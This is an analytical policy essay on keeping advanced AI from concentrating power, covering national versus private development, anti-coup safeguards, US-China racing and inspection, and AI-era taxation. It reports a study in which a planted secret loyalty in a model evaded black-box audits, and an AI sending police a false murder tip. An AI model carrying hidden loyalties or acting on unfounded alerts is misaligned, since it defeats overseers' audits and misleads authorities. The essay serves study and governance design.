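Bullock and colleagues apply to AI Acemoglu and Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor" between a state that is too weak and one that is too strong. The idea helps explain why fear of corporate power and fear of state power can both be justified. If the state is too weak, companies and criminals could use AI to hide their activities behind synthetic identities and financial structures that no official can untangle, and the government couldn't protect people from them.

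If the state becomes too strong, officials could enforce every law against everyone. Bullock and colleagues give the example of Tesla's self-driving software, which had learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. American regulators had the company recall that version in 2022, though police usually ignore human drivers who do the same thing. Legislators write many laws on the assumption that officials will use discretion, so perfect enforcement could make life oppressive without any change in the law. But officials can also use discretion to pick on people they dislike.

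The corridor balances the state against society, but it doesn't account for powerful AI companies, which count as part of society even though citizens don't control them. A state could be too weak to restrain such a company yet strong enough, using the company's products, to watch everyone else. Balancing government against business would then do little to protect ordinary people, especially if the two cooperated.

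### One national project or several firms

The more people a plot needs, the more likely it is to fail. If a plot needs 20 people, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of refusing or talking, the chance that all 20 go along is only about 12 per cent. If AI cuts the number to three, the chance rises to about 73 per cent. In practice people's choices are not independent, because they watch each other. Refusals can spread, but so can the belief that a coup has already succeeded.

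| | One national project | Several private firms |
|---|---|---|
| Who must consent to misuse | A director and perhaps the president, once AI has replaced most researchers | A chief executive and a few staff, but rival firms and the government can still oppose them |
| Separate systems | One, so a hidden loyalty or flaw could reach every agency | Several, which can monitor each other if they were built independently |
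| Who can inspect | Cleared officials and legislators, with few equally skilled outsiders to help them | Public testers and private auditors, some of them with experience at rival firms |
| What everyone else can use | Whatever the government permits | Whatever the firms compete to sell, usually not their most dangerous models |

Having several firms also means having several leaders who might try to seize power. Suppose each leader has a 2 per cent chance of trying. With five firms, the chance that at least one tries is nearly 10 per cent. If rivals and officials stop 19 attempts in 20, the risk of a successful seizure is about 0.5 per cent. A single project has only one leader, but if half of attempts there would succeed, the risk is 1 per cent. Dividing development among five firms is therefore safer only if it makes each attempt at least about five times less likely to succeed.

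Whether spreading power across several companies makes it safer depends on how independent they are. They may all answer to the same president, and competition can weaken the effect of one company's refusal. When Anthropic wanted to limit how the Pentagon used its models, its main rivals accepted any lawful use. Defence contractors might also all use the same leading model to design their weapons, in which case buying from five contractors would not produce five independent systems.

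A national project could widen access by licensing many companies to adapt and sell its models. Forethought considers such arrangements less reliable than competition, because a government can withdraw a licence, whereas a firm with competitors has to sell good products to survive. Having several firms also makes a mistake easier to correct, since a government can merge laboratories later but would find it much harder to break up a project that had become more capable than everyone else. For both reasons, several firms under strong public oversight look somewhat safer at present.

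That judgement is mostly about safety for Americans. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that the first project to build human-level AI might become a de facto world government if progress then accelerated enough. About 96 per cent of people live outside the United States and could not vote out an American president or the head of an American company.

### Safeguards against misuse

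**Divided authority.** No one person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officers. The most dangerous ones could require approval from two or more senior officials, and perhaps a judge could veto them. This would block the president in the earlier example, but not a hacker who bypassed the chain of command. Buying AI from independent suppliers helps protect against hackers and hidden loyalties, and the June 2026 memorandum told national-security agencies to make it easier to use several suppliers. Dividing authority slows decisions, so an army would probably demand exceptions for missile defence. Those exceptions should cover only weapons that are of little use in a coup.

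**AI that refuses unlawful orders.** *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents in government should be loyal to their users only within the law, and calls agents without this limit "AI henchmen". Older proposals would have translated a few laws into computer code. Current models can read statutes and court decisions directly, so developers could train them to obey a broad set of laws, including the core of constitutional and criminal law.

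O'Keefe and colleagues consider this most important in government because the usual alternative, suing or punishing people afterwards, works badly there. Legal immunity often protects officials and the state. In 2024 the US Supreme Court gave presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts, and a president can also pardon subordinates who commit federal crimes. An AI agent that refuses an illegal order prevents the harm without relying on a later prosecution, which may never happen. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan 2025), by two of the same lawyers, says governments should verify that AI agents will obey the law, even when instructed to break it, before giving them public power.

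The difficult cases arise when the law is unclear or the AI doesn't know the facts. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts may disagree about what is legal, and officials could feed the AI a false account of events. A sensible default would be to refuse any irreversible use of force until a court had ruled, though an enemy could exploit the delay. Some dangerous acts, such as giving a company's own model a hidden loyalty, may not be illegal, so legislators would have to forbid them specifically. Much of this is still unsettled, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarise discussions among more than forty scholars without presenting a consensus.

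**Access for legislators and courts.** The American Constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time. This is a strong check on an army of people, who need regular pay, but a much weaker one on robots the government already owns. Congress would need to know what the government's AI can do, who is using it and with how much compute. Davidson and colleagues want members from all the major parties to receive this information, and want legislators to be able to use the best strategic AI. That would make it harder for a president to outmanoeuvre them or to build up forces in secret. To review what officials ordered the AI to do, courts would need records of the orders and the AI's responses.

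**Audits for hidden loyalties.** Auditors may learn very little about a model just by talking to it. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a loyalty in a model and found that outside tests mostly missed it, while checks of the training data found it. Rival firms are therefore less likely to expose each other, since they rarely see each other's training data. Auditors need a legal right to see that data, the training code and the records of who changed them. Developers can also make a loyalty harder to insert by giving separate teams control of different stages of training and having several people review the code. Storing a digital fingerprint of the finished weights in several places would reveal any later tampering, but not a loyalty already present when the fingerprint was made.

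**Limits on domestic surveillance.** In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff for some 16 million people. The same ratio in the United States would require about 1.9 million staff, whom a government would have to recruit, pay and trust. AI could do most of their reading and listening, so the law has to impose the limit that labour costs once did. Laws could restrict how long agencies keep records, stop them from combining databases, and require a judge's approval for each person they search for. Bullock and colleagues also recommend privacy technology that reveals one necessary fact without exposing the whole file. These measures would do little against a sudden coup, but they would help people organise against a government that was slowly slipping out of their control.

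When an AI working for the government seriously refuses an order, someone outside the chain of command should learn of it. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than do it. A third official carried out the order, but the public outcry led Congress to begin impeachment proceedings, and Nixon resigned the next August. The refusals mattered because they were public. If an AI refuses an order in private, the president can try another model.

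Davidson and colleagues would let AI alert independent bodies when someone asks for help with a coup, and would protect human whistleblowers from retaliation. Automatic alerts could overwhelm investigators with mistakes like the false murder tip that Claude sent to Philadelphia's police, so a person should check each alert before anyone acts on it. Whistleblower laws protect nobody if AI has replaced all the staff, so governments and laboratories would need to keep some people in important positions even after machines could do the work more cheaply.

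### Who enforces the safeguards?

Each of these measures relies partly on the institution it is supposed to restrain. A president appoints the officers who share control of the weapons, a company writes the rules that its own AI follows, and a legislature under a president's influence can repeal the limits on surveillance. Forethought's researchers asked what would stop a centralised project from ignoring its checks once it became very powerful, and they had seen no plan that came close to being strong enough.

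Davidson and colleagues accept that a determined leader could remove many of the safeguards. They reply that a leader would find some hard to remove alone, because a company can build limits into the AI it sells to a government, and the government can't change the contract by itself. Other powerful people also have a reason to defend the safeguards, because they would lose influence without them. Many leaders might consider seizing power only if an easy opportunity arose, and safeguards could prevent that. Nobody yet knows who will be in a position to seize power, so almost everyone has an interest in making it difficult.

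This reply is good for the early stages, because removing a safeguard takes time and attracts attention, and the people who still run the courts, the army and the laboratories can respond. Once AI has replaced them, the reply is poor, because anyone who still objected would have no work to withhold. The order of events therefore matters. A legislature that required independent audits and a divided command before the army bought autonomous weapons could refuse to pay for any that didn't meet those requirements. If it waited until afterwards, it would have to ask the people who controlled the weapons to give up some of that control.

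### What would favour one side

The case for direct public control depends partly on how far ahead the leading developer is. While several companies stay within months of each other, each has rivals capable of resisting it. If one pulled more than a year ahead and the gap kept growing, private development would amount to a monopoly, and the case would be much stronger. It would also be stronger if a company hid a model's abilities from inspectors or defied a court order.

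Concentrated power would look less safe with the state if an army gave one official sole command of its autonomous weapons, or if a government punished suppliers for building legal limits into their products. A president ignoring court rulings on the use of AI would be an even clearer warning, because most of the proposed safeguards assume that officials obey judges.

Testing the safeguards could narrow the disagreement. Independent teams could plant hidden loyalties in models and see whether government auditors found them. They could also give military AI realistic but illegal orders in simulations, some apparently from the president, and count how often it complied. If auditors found nearly all the loyalties and the AI reliably refused, a national project would be considerably less dangerous than it looks now. If the auditors failed even with full access to the training data, neither a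 government nor a company should be trusted to run an army on a single model.

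## Would rival states race or agree?

A government can make its own developers wait, submit to audits or stop, but it has no authority over laboratories abroad. If foreign developers carry on, a country that limits its own may lose its lead without making anyone much safer. Critics raise this objection against almost every AI policy. Its strength depends on how much danger a race would add and whether rivals could check each other's promises.

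### When racing pays

In an example with purely illustrative numbers, two states can each race to build superintelligence or hold back. The winner gains 10, the loser loses 10, and a disaster makes each of them lose 100. A state that races alone gains 10 but adds a risk of disaster, *r*, so its expected gain is 10 − 100*r*, which is positive only if *r* is below 10 per cent.

The limit is the same if the rival is already racing. A state that holds back loses 10, while one that joins is equally likely to win or lose 10, for an average of zero. Before damage, joining therefore still leaves it 10 better off than holding back, and it still adds 100*r* in expected damage. If both states hold back, each gets zero.

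| Risk each racer adds | Race alone | Both race | Hold back while the rival races | Policy that follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | −2 | −11 | Race, since a pact would save only 2 |
| 5% | 5 | −10 | −15 | Race, unless a pact also binds the rival |
| 15% | −5 | −30 | −25 | Hold back, and try to stop the rival |

At 5 per cent, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off by 10 if neither raced. AI companies face the same dilemma, but they can ask a government to bind them all, while states have no higher authority to ask.

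Governments may also disagree about the risk. Suppose one puts it at 2 per cent and the other at 20. The confident government expects to gain 8 by racing alone. The worried one expects to lose 30 from that race, 10 because its rival wins and 20 because of the danger. The worried government could offer its rival something worth 15 to stop, which would leave both better off, but it might also decide that it would lose less by sabotaging its rival.

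A lead also gives a state more reason to race. If one state has an 80 per cent chance of winning, a race is worth 6 to it before counting the danger, so it prefers racing to a pact whenever each side adds a risk of less than 3 per cent. The trailing state prefers the pact at any level of risk. This fits the public positions of the American government, which resists international rules, and the Chinese government, which calls for them, although China also has other reasons.

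Evidence that AI is dangerous may not be enough to stop a race. A government could believe that a race carries a 40 per cent chance of disaster and still join, if it thought its rival's project accounted for 38 of those percentage points and its own would add only 2.

### Threats, inspections and bargains

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a strategy based on the threat of sabotage. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect states to spy on each other's AI projects and disable any that seems about to give its owner dominance. An attacker might first secretly spoil a training run, then hack the power supply or cooling, and bomb the data centre if nothing else worked. Because every government knows its own project is exposed to such attacks, in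 their view, none would try to gain dominance this way. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Nuclear deterrence depends on an event that nobody can miss, but a bid for superintelligence might look like any other training run. A government would have to guess from stolen documents when to strike, and it could strike too early or too late. Sabotage would only delay a developer that had copies of its weights elsewhere. Hardening data centres, as Harris and Harris recommend, would weaken the deterrent by making one side's project harder to attack. The threat of sabotage is probably more useful as a reason to negotiate than as a permanent arrangement.

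In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, describes three designs that rely more on incentives. He begins with national rules under which companies notify their government before a frontier training run and auditors check large data centres. An International AI Agency would then monitor whether each country's rules met a common standard, and eventually inspect data centres. It would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, has suggested a similar body that might include China.

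The IAEA can't punish anyone. It reports violations to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States and China both have vetoes. An AI agency with the same arrangement could tell the world that one of them had cheated, but any penalty would have to come from other states.

Belfield proposes restricting access to chips as a penalty. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified its rules. This is workable because there are few suppliers. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, compared with between 6 and 59 worldwide for each sensitive nuclear item on the international control list.

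This bargain would appeal strongly to most countries, but least to China. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Chinese firms had ordered few of the second-tier Nvidia chips they may buy under licence because China was trying to build its own. He thought China was probably many years behind. Chinese commentators quoted in Asia Times in July argued that more American restrictions would only speed up China's self-sufficiency. If Bessent is right about the gap, the United States could still offer chips in return for inspections, but the offer will lose value as Chinese chips improve.

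Belfield's third design is a partnership in which the United States, its allies and their companies would train frontier models together at heavily guarded sites. He expected that by 2030 a single training run might use 2 × 10²⁹ operations, tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, which almost no company could afford alone. The partnership would begin with a pilot project, grow if the pilot succeeded, absorb the remaining private projects and only then seek agreements with adversaries. Allies would get access to the results and some say over how the partnership used them. This order is risky because China would face a single Western project for years before anyone offered it an agreement, and by the logic of deterrence it would have strong reason to sabotage that project.

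Other proposals would make the project international from the start, as twelve European states did when they founded the physics laboratory CERN in 1954. Each member state has one vote, and CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. That publication rule would suit AI safety research, but applying it to the weights of a frontier model would be reckless.

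Forethought's researchers have suggested Intelsat as a model instead. The United States and ten other countries set it up in 1964 to run a global satellite network. Members voted according to their investment, and the American share began at about 61 per cent. A country leading in AI might accept such terms because it would keep most of the control, and smaller members would get a service they couldn't build themselves. But the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and later founded a rival network. A similar AI project might unite America's allies without doing anything about the race with China.

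### What inspectors could check

States have accepted intrusive inspections before. Under a 1987 treaty banning medium-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory and examined large vehicles as they left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. But the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons has no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. Inspectors can count AI chips at the factory gate, as they did missiles, but AI research, like biological weapons research, is much harder to inspect.

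| | What inspectors could establish | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | How many the main factories make, who bought them, and whether a sample is where the owner says | A small share that someone diverted, or output from a secret factory |
| Data centres | Size, power use and cooling, from satellites and visits | What the chips are doing |
| Declared training runs | Roughly how much compute the developer used, and how the model does on agreed tests | Better training methods that the developer keeps to itself |
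| Undeclared training runs | Chips that are busy when their owner says they are idle | Work spread over many small sites, or disguised as serving customers |

Belfield proposes giving every advanced chip a unique number, recording each sale and having auditors check chips at random. Suppose a country owns 10 million chips and secretly diverts 10,000, or one in a thousand. Auditors who tried to find 3,000 randomly chosen chips would have about a 95 per cent chance of discovering at least one missing. They would need to be quick, because 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 290 days. Satellites probably wouldn't identify the hidden cluster, because it would use roughly 14 megawatts, which is normal for a commercial data centre.

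Checking what chips are doing is harder. Under one proposal Belfield describes, auditors would send cryptographic puzzles to randomly selected chips. If a chip took too long to solve one, it might be working on an undeclared run. The auditors would learn whether the chip was busy but not what it was working on, which might make the method acceptable to companies and armies with secrets to protect. The method would not catch an owner who declared the chip busy but lied about the job.

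Inspectors would have the most trouble with better training methods, because these need no extra chips. Belfield warned that big improvements in such methods would make his designs much less useful, and the acceleration METR found at Anthropic was not due to faster growth in compute.

Imperfect inspections can deter cheating if states that are caught face a large enough penalty. In the example with a 5 per cent risk, a state that races secretly while its rival holds back gains 5. Suppose that a state caught before it wins instead faces a penalty worth 20, such as other states cutting off its chips. Cheating is then no longer worthwhile once the chance of being caught exceeds 20 per cent. Without a penalty, even inspectors who caught most cheats would deter very little.

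### What Washington and Beijing have written down

Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. According to the Chinese text in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two countries agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, hold the next exchange in November, and open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

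The White House published nearly the same terms. The American fact sheet does not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to the White House, both leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua's English text calls it AI throughout. The difference is harmless, but it shows how loosely the two governments had coordinated their accounts.

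Trump's officials were careful to limit what they had agreed to. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Bessent was more ambitious on 10 November, when he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). According to the same report, Trump had been reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

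Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Trump announced the next day that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". Bessent told CNBC that they had also agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. Later in the interview, he described a narrower promise, that neither country would launch a major military operation without human involvement. The broader promise would require a person to approve every shot by an automatic missile defence, while the narrower one would not restrict most autonomous weapons.

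China's account supports neither version. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, but it does not mention guardrails or weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. The understanding would be extremely hard to verify, because a drone that needs a person's approval can look identical to one that doesn't, and an army could switch between the two with a software update.

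In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi set a modest precedent by affirming that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put this in writing. They added no way to verify compliance, but officers on each side can cite the written promise when they object to a new system. The Shenzhen understanding doesn't yet give them anything to cite.

### How China governs its own developers

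The Cairo Review calls China's approach to AI "state steering" and considers it mostly misleading to assume, as many people in Washington do, that China could nationalise its AI laboratories overnight. Chinese officials already influence companies through Communist Party channels, security reviews, compulsory registration of models, public purchasing and the allocation of compute, so they have little need to own them. A takeover might also drive away the young engineers who made the companies valuable. So far, China's policy looks more like soft nationalisation than a Manhattan Project, although American supporters of a national project often cite the danger of a unified Chinese one.

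China's economic planning agency announced on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for a system's whole life cycle, ifeng reported. In October, China had already proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites and apps, almost the reverse of the American order that shut down Fable 5. It also exempts technology that developers have already made public. China would therefore keep tighter control of its unpublished methods while its downloadable models continued to spread.

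The clearest Chinese statement on catastrophic risk appeared on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (roughly, "How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"; 青原, 2026) warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals people did not intend and even threaten human survival. It says no country can manage such dangers alone. It also blames unnamed countries for destroying trust with export controls and exclusive clubs, which it says has held back cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. The same day, the US Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

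Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But jacquesthibs cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view, and the essay does not call for slowing down. The Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Someone with influence in Beijing evidently thinks the added risk is well above zero, but the essay gives little sign that the leadership would give up anything to reduce that risk.

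### The United Nations and countries without frontier developers

The United Nations has two new bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and is led by Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments, companies and campaigners. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Dialogue first met in Geneva in July, with all 193 member states invited, and will meet again in New York in May 2027. That session is the last in the Dialogue's current mandate, while the panel has a three-year mandate.

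The panel's first report, presented in Geneva, warned that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. It deliberately made no policy recommendations. This restriction is sensible because American and Chinese officials are more likely to accept a shared set of facts from a body that isn't also telling them what to do. But it means the United Nations currently has no plan for limiting frontier AI and no power to inspect anyone.

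In the consultations before Geneva, governments ranked building up their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The concentration of computing power helps explain the governments' preference. According to the panel, the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 per cent, which leaves about 10 per cent for all other countries.

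China and the United States, the two leaders, are each recruiting other countries. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, and the American-led Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals, had 24 signatories by the end of June. A smaller country should probably keep ties with both, partly because either could cut it off, as happened to Fable 5's foreign users. In return for joining, it could ask for what it will need in a crisis, such as computing time, training for its own model testers and early warning of incidents.

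The incident channel between the United States and China includes no other country, although a runaway AI system would not stop at their borders. After Chernobyl in April 1986, governments took only five months to adopt a convention that requires states to notify any country an accident might affect. Countries without frontier developers could start drafting a similar convention for AI now, including the definition of an incident that the United States and China have left out.

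Some of these countries also have leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so Dutch export licences affect every frontier developer. The European Union can keep a model out of a very large market. Countries that offer cheap electricity to data centres could make inspections a condition of the permit, though one that did so alone might lose the investment to a neighbour.

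Smaller states could also develop ways to verify a treaty before one exists. In 1976 Sweden led the creation of an international group of scientists to work out how to detect nuclear tests with earthquake sensors. The group worked through some of the worst years of the Cold War, and its methods were ready when governments agreed a test ban in 1996. Governments may not have 20 years to prepare for AI, but engineers from neutral countries could begin testing chip registries and remote monitoring immediately.

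### Signs that agreement is feasible

So far neither the United States nor China has given up anything it wanted. The leaders were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could publish a single text on military AI and settle what counts as an incident. It would be a better sign if either government used the channel to report something embarrassing about its own developers. Another country might mistake an event like the unintended attack on Hugging Face for a deliberate attack.

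The two governments could also test the same model and compare results. Several strong Chinese models are free to download, so American and Chinese testers could begin without sharing any secrets. If they could not agree on how dangerous these models were, they would have little chance of agreeing about hidden ones.

The most informative trial would involve one data centre in each country. The host would hide an undeclared training run among the ordinary work, and the visitors would try to find it without seeing anyone's code. After enough attempts, both sides would know roughly how often inspectors succeed. Finding one hidden run in three would be enough, since the example requires only 20 per cent, provided that other states really would punish a cheat. If inspectors found only one in twenty, no realistic penalty would make a limit on training runs credible, and negotiators would do better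 to focus on counting chips.

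## Who would receive the income, and how would the state be funded?

Most rich countries raise much of their revenue from wages, through income tax and payroll contributions, and tax capital more lightly. If AI takes over paid work and income shifts from wages to capital, these governments will lose revenue just as more people need support.

The American federal government gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages. It collected about $4.49 trillion in the first ten months of fiscal 2026, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Monthly Treasury Statement* (2026). Individual income taxes provided 53 per cent of this, social insurance contributions 34 per cent, corporate income tax 7 per cent, customs duties 3 per cent, and other sources 3 per cent. The individual income tax figure includes some tax on capital, because individuals also pay income tax on dividends and capital gains.

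Suppose 10 per cent of national income moves from wages, which the state taxes at 25 per cent, to profits, which it taxes at 15 per cent. The government loses 2.5 per cent of national income in wage taxes and gains 1.5 per cent in profit taxes, so its revenue falls by 1 per cent of national income. In the United States that would be roughly $300 billion a year, on top of a deficit of $1.99 trillion in fiscal 2026, according to Reuters' *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026).

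Economic growth would make up some of the loss. If wages and profits each started at half of national income, revenue would fall from 20 to 19 per cent of that income, and an economy about 5 per cent larger would raise as much money as before. But people in richer countries usually want better hospitals and schools.

*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) estimates how these effects would combine in the European Union. In its main scenario, machines take over another 5 per cent of tasks in private firms and 2.5 per cent in public services, and output grows by 12 per cent. The deficit still rises by nearly 1 per cent of output if public services grow by the 11.3 per cent that people would want, but it falls by 1.5 per cent of output if governments hold services at their present level. Services could grow by 7.3 per cent without widening the deficit. The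 model assumes that displaced workers find other jobs, so the deficit would be larger if many of them needed benefits instead.

### What has happened to wages so far

American workers' pay and benefits fell to 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 could become the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* gives a higher figure because it covers businesses outside farming and includes an estimate for the self-employed, so the two figures don't show a fall of three points in three months.

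AI can't have caused most of the decline, because most of it had happened by about 2010. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that the business measure fell from 66.2 per cent in late 1960 to 53.7 per cent in early 2026, and had mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010. Economists disagree about how much of the decline came from weaker bargaining power, earlier automation and changes in how businesses record income (*American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output*, International Business Times, 2026). AI may have contributed recently without replacing any workers, because chipmakers earn very large profits from data centre construction.

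Productivity figures don't yet point to mass automation either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour was 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier, which is close to the average since the 1940s. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, said in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) that the economy's surprising productivity gains so far predate AI.

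The evidence on jobs is mixed. Erik Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues studied American payroll records in 2025 and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13 per cent relative to other workers. The same year, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard compared surveys of Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations with official records, and ruled out average effects on pay or hours of more than about 2 per cent. Both findings could be right, since an employer can stop hiring beginners without dismissing existing staff or cutting their pay. Both studies concern much weaker models than those of late 2026.

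Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, gave a similar picture in November 2026. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports that he saw "relatively little displacement" so far, but signs that AI was replacing younger, less experienced workers in some sectors. He thought the outcome would depend heavily on competition. If AI became a cheap commodity, small firms everywhere could use it, but if a few developers dominated, they could keep most of the gains for their owners. Those owners are a fairly small group, since the richest tenth of American households hold nearly nine-tenths of household-owned shares.

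### Taxes

Governments can respond by collecting money in new ways, by paying it out in new ways, or both.

| Instrument | How it works | When it pays out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption tax | Adds a percentage to what people buy | At once, where the system exists | Owners reinvest their income instead of spending it |
| Profits tax | Takes a share of company income after deductions | Once companies report taxable profits | Companies deduct investment or report profits abroad |
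| Land tax | Charges owners for the value of a site without its buildings | Every year, whatever AI does | Raises too little |
| Compute tax | Charges for chips or for using them | As soon as data centres run | Investment falls or moves abroad |
| Public wealth fund | The state owns shares and spends or distributes the returns | When shares pay dividends or the fund sells them | Prices crash, or politicians divert the money |
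| Windfall clause | A company promises to give away part of any enormous profits | Only after extraordinary success | The company abandons its promise |
| Basic income | Everyone receives the same regular payment | Every month | The cost outruns the revenue |
| Wage insurance | Covers part of the gap when someone takes a lower-paid job | After the person finds work | There are no jobs to find |
| Automatic benefits | Payments begin when a statistic crosses a set level | Within months of a measured shock | The statistic misses slow change |

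Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, recommend different taxes for two stages. In the first, when AI does much of the work but people still consume most of what it produces, the main tax would be on consumption, because owners of capital pay it whenever they spend. A 25 per cent tax on purchases means that $100 buys only $80 worth of goods, so it has the same effect as a 20 per cent tax on wages combined with a one-off 20 per cent tax on existing wealth.

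The usual objection to a consumption tax is that it falls hardest on poorer people, because they spend a larger share of their income. A government can reverse this by returning the money equally. If it charged 25 per cent and paid everyone $10,000 a year, someone who bought $30,000 worth of goods would pay $7,500 in tax and gain $2,500 overall, while someone who bought $200,000 worth would lose $40,000. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) finds that such a tax reduces inequality when it funds a basic income, but increases it when the government spends the proceeds on investment or AI subsidies.

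It is difficult to tax profits without discouraging investment. Economists distinguish the normal return, which investors need before they will risk their money, from rents, which are anything above that. A tax on rents alone would not discourage investment, but officials can't easily tell the two apart. Suppose investors put $1 billion into each of ten laboratories, nine fail, and the tenth becomes worth $15 billion. A 90 per cent tax on the winner's $14 billion gain would leave them with $2.4 billion of their original $10 billion, so few people would invest in the next ten. The government could refund a share of the losses, but that would mean paying the backers of failed laboratories.

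The ordinary corporate tax has the opposite problem, because companies can deduct what they spend on equipment. The Joint Economic Committee's *June 2026 Fiscal Update* (2026) shows American corporate tax receipts falling from $366 billion to $279 billion in the first nine months of the fiscal year, despite the AI boom. One reason is probably that Congress made deductions for investment more generous in 2025. Companies building data centres quickly can therefore pay little tax for years.

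In theory, land is better to tax, since nobody can move it or make less of it. Korinek and Lockwood apply the same reasoning to radio frequencies, satellite orbits and perhaps unique datasets. They are much less keen on taxing compute or robots in the first stage, because companies would then buy less of the equipment that makes the economy richer. Instead, they would tax AI services that people buy for themselves and exempt those that businesses use in production.

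*Position* (2026) argues that researchers should prioritise one such charge, a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. A fixed charge would need constant revision as token prices changed, because a tax of $1 per million tokens adds 10 per cent when they cost $10 but doubles the price when they cost $1. Charging a percentage of the bill would avoid this problem, but people running free models on their own computers would pay nothing.

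Anton Korinek's advice to leave compute untaxed for now follows from a standard result in tax theory that dates from 1971. AI companies would benefit from this advice, and Import AI notes that Korinek now works at one of them, Anthropic. The stronger objection is that a government that leaves compute untaxed while AI companies are still fairly weak may be unable to tax it once they have more political power.

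In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, AI systems or a few very rich owners reinvest most of the output, so a consumption tax does not apply to it. The state would then have to take a share of the capital each year. In their simplest model, the best share equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 per cent a year. With slightly different assumptions, it is about 11 per cent.

A lower tax rate on AI capital can eventually raise more revenue than a higher one, because it leaves more capital to grow. If $100 trillion of AI capital grows by 20 per cent a year before tax, a 4 per cent rate raises $4.8 trillion in the first year and an 11 per cent rate raises $13.2 trillion. After about 13 years, the lower rate would raise more each year. These figures hold only if the owners still obey the tax authority.

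### Public stakes and windfalls

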